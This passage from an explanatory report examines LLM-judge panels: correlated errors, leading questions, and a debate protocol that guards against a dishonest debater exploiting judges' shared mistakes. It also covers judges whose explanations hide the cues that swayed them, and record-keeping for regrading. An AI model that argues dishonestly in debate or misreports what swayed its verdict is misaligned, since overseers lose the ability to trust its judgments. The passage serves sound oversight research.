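In the study by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of human panels that voted rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When confident members' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the case after the debate did not improve accuracy further, and a discussion with two LLMs brought no reliable gain either.

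Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of LLM judges, and panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion made some panels worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Members of these panels tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of seven copies, minority members with the right answer gave it up 17 per cent of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 9 per cent of the time.

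In mixed panels of seven, drawn from five models, the corresponding figures were 11 and 28 per cent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. The members of mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so it is unclear whether the models or the personalities caused the difference.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found even less benefit among small models that checked answers against a reference solution. Majority voting added 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy of about 89 per cent, and debate among the judges lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested.

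The likely reason is that LLM judges make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had each model judge the same pairs of answers several times and measured how strongly its errors were correlated. A correlation of 0 would mean the errors are independent, and 1 would mean all the votes on an item are right or wrong together. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

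A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two votes. The formula compares the variance of the average vote with what it would be if the votes were independent. At a correlation of 0.7, nine votes are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.7) = 9 / 6.6, or about 1.4 independent votes. At 0.95, they are equivalent to about 1.05. Adding more judges hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.7 even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43 independent votes.

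Yang and colleagues use a related model to predict how often a majority vote is right. If nine judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are correlated at 0.7, the model predicts that the majority will be right about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if the errors were independent. The predictions closely matched their results. One small Qwen3 judge was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote and 48.2 per cent with five.

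Yang and colleagues found that panels mixing models from different companies also did worse than independent errors would predict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports an example involving Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, three LLM judges from other companies repeated its wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if their errors had been independent. Some of the supposed mistakes may be errors in the human labels, which would make the judges look more alike than they are.

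A leading question put to the whole panel makes matters worse, because it pushes every judge the same way. Suppose each judge passes a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time with a neutral question and 60 per cent of the time with a slanted one. Even if the judges' errors are otherwise independent, a majority of nine would pass the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time with the neutral question and 73 per cent with the slanted one. The panel is then wrong more often than a single judge given the same slanted question, and its large majorities make the verdict look well supported.

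A developer can put the reversed form of a neutral question to about half the panel, which takes no more queries than asking every member the same question. This would not help if all the members read the same misleading passage.

### Errors that judges share

Debate has the same weakness if its judges share a mistake, because a dishonest debater can build a case on that mistake. In a post for the UK AI Security Institute, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, suggests a way to tolerate a limited number of such mistakes even when nobody knows where they are. The post is about human judges, but the reasoning would also apply to LLM judges.

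One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Some steps in Alice's argument depend on a person's answer to a question. Bob picks a small share of all possible questions, say 1 per cent, on which he thinks people are unreliable. If one of those questions comes up in the debate, Bob may replace the person's answer with any other he likes. Alice can therefore win only if her argument would survive errors on any 1 per cent of questions.

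Bob could cheat by deciding which questions to reject as the debate goes along. To prevent this, the protocol copies Bob at the start and asks the copy whether to reject each question, resetting it between questions. The researchers can test the copy on sample questions to check that it does not reject too many. This method is adapted from the cross-examination protocol of Barnes and colleagues, which also uses earlier copies.

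It is hard to decide what the 1 per cent should be a share of. People might be wrong about 1 per cent of ordinary questions, yet skilled debaters could steer towards those questions, so that most of the answers in a debate were wrong. A commenter on the post also pointed out that the few questions relevant to one hard claim may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule the answers to all of them and leave Alice unable to prove anything.

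The allowance is also hard to choose when nobody knows the right answers. Irving suggests checking some answers with larger and more expert teams, or raising the allowance until debate stops being useful and then lowering it a little. Neither would make up for careless wording, because a leading phrase in every question could easily cause mistakes on far more than 1 per cent of them.

### Records and appeal

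A developer can regrade the responses only if someone has kept the judge's input. Benchmarks often publish only a score, without the equivalent of the transcript an appeal court uses. For each verdict, the developer should save the complete prompt, including context, and the judge's exact version and settings.

Auditors cannot rely on a judge's own explanation to reveal what swayed its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) adds irrelevant details to prompts, such as the supposed age of a response or the gender of its author, and checks whether judges that change their verdicts acknowledge why. *Value Leakage* found that when model names swayed its graders, the graders did not acknowledge it. An auditor who had only the explanations might never learn that a judge had seen a name.

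The record also has to cover what happens after the judge answers. Yang and colleagues learned this when they had pairs of judges debate their verdicts. When a very small Qwen3 model debated with a much stronger one, accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. But when the software could not find a verdict in a reply, it recorded a vote for answer A in the first round and repeated the previous verdict in later rounds. The team had not saved the replies or noted when this happened, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from debate. They now recommend saving the raw replies, every intermediate verdict and the rule for unreadable answers, and reporting how many answers the software could read.

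If the full record was kept, a second judge can rehear the case under a neutral question, without seeing the earlier verdict. The developer should have a random sample of unchallenged cases reheard along with the challenged ones, because people are more likely to challenge verdicts they dislike.

Changing the judge and the wording at the same time makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose the original judge passed 70 per cent of responses with a leading question, and a newer judge passes 57 per cent with a neutral one. The 13-point drop could come from the wording, the new judge or both. If the original judge passes 58 per cent with the neutral question, the wording probably accounts for about 12 of the 13 points. This comparison requires access to the original model, which its owner may have withdrawn. A newer version is not always a close replacement. Yang and colleagues found little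 difference between successive MiniMax releases, but moving from the smallest Qwen3 judge in their study to the next size up raised accuracy on one benchmark from 46 to 62 per cent.

Regrading everything may be too expensive. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a statistical model that can estimate the effect of the grader and the quality of the responses together. It treats each score as the combined result of several influences, such as whether a person or an LLM did the grading, how long the response was and which model wrote it. It also gives a range of uncertainty for each influence. A simple version for pass-or-fail grades would be

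log[p / (1 − p)] = a + m + g + i

where *p* is the probability of a pass, *a* is a baseline, *m* is the effect of the model being tested and *g* is the effect of the grader or the wording. The last term, *i*, allows for a grader or wording that favours one model in particular.

Suppose a judge given a neutral question passes 50 per cent of model A's responses and 60 per cent of model B's. If a leading question raises the log-odds of a pass by 1 for both models, the pass rates become 73 and 80 per cent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, though neither model has changed. The gap in log-odds stays the same, so the analysis can separate the effect of the wording from the difference between the models.

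This works only if the data contain the right comparisons. If the developer used the leading question for every response from A and the neutral question for every response from B, the pass rates would be 73 and 60 per cent, and no calculation could separate the effect of the wording from the difference between the models. Regrading a random sample from each model with the other question would solve this. If every grader shares the same bias, the calculation also needs careful human labels, or it will treat the bias as part of the baseline.

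A training run is harder to correct than a published score. By the time anyone notices the leading question, the model has learned from the rewards that question produced, and regrading the old responses does not undo that learning. The developer would have to retrain from a copy of the model saved before the slanted rewards. A dated record of every reward prompt would at least show how far back to go.
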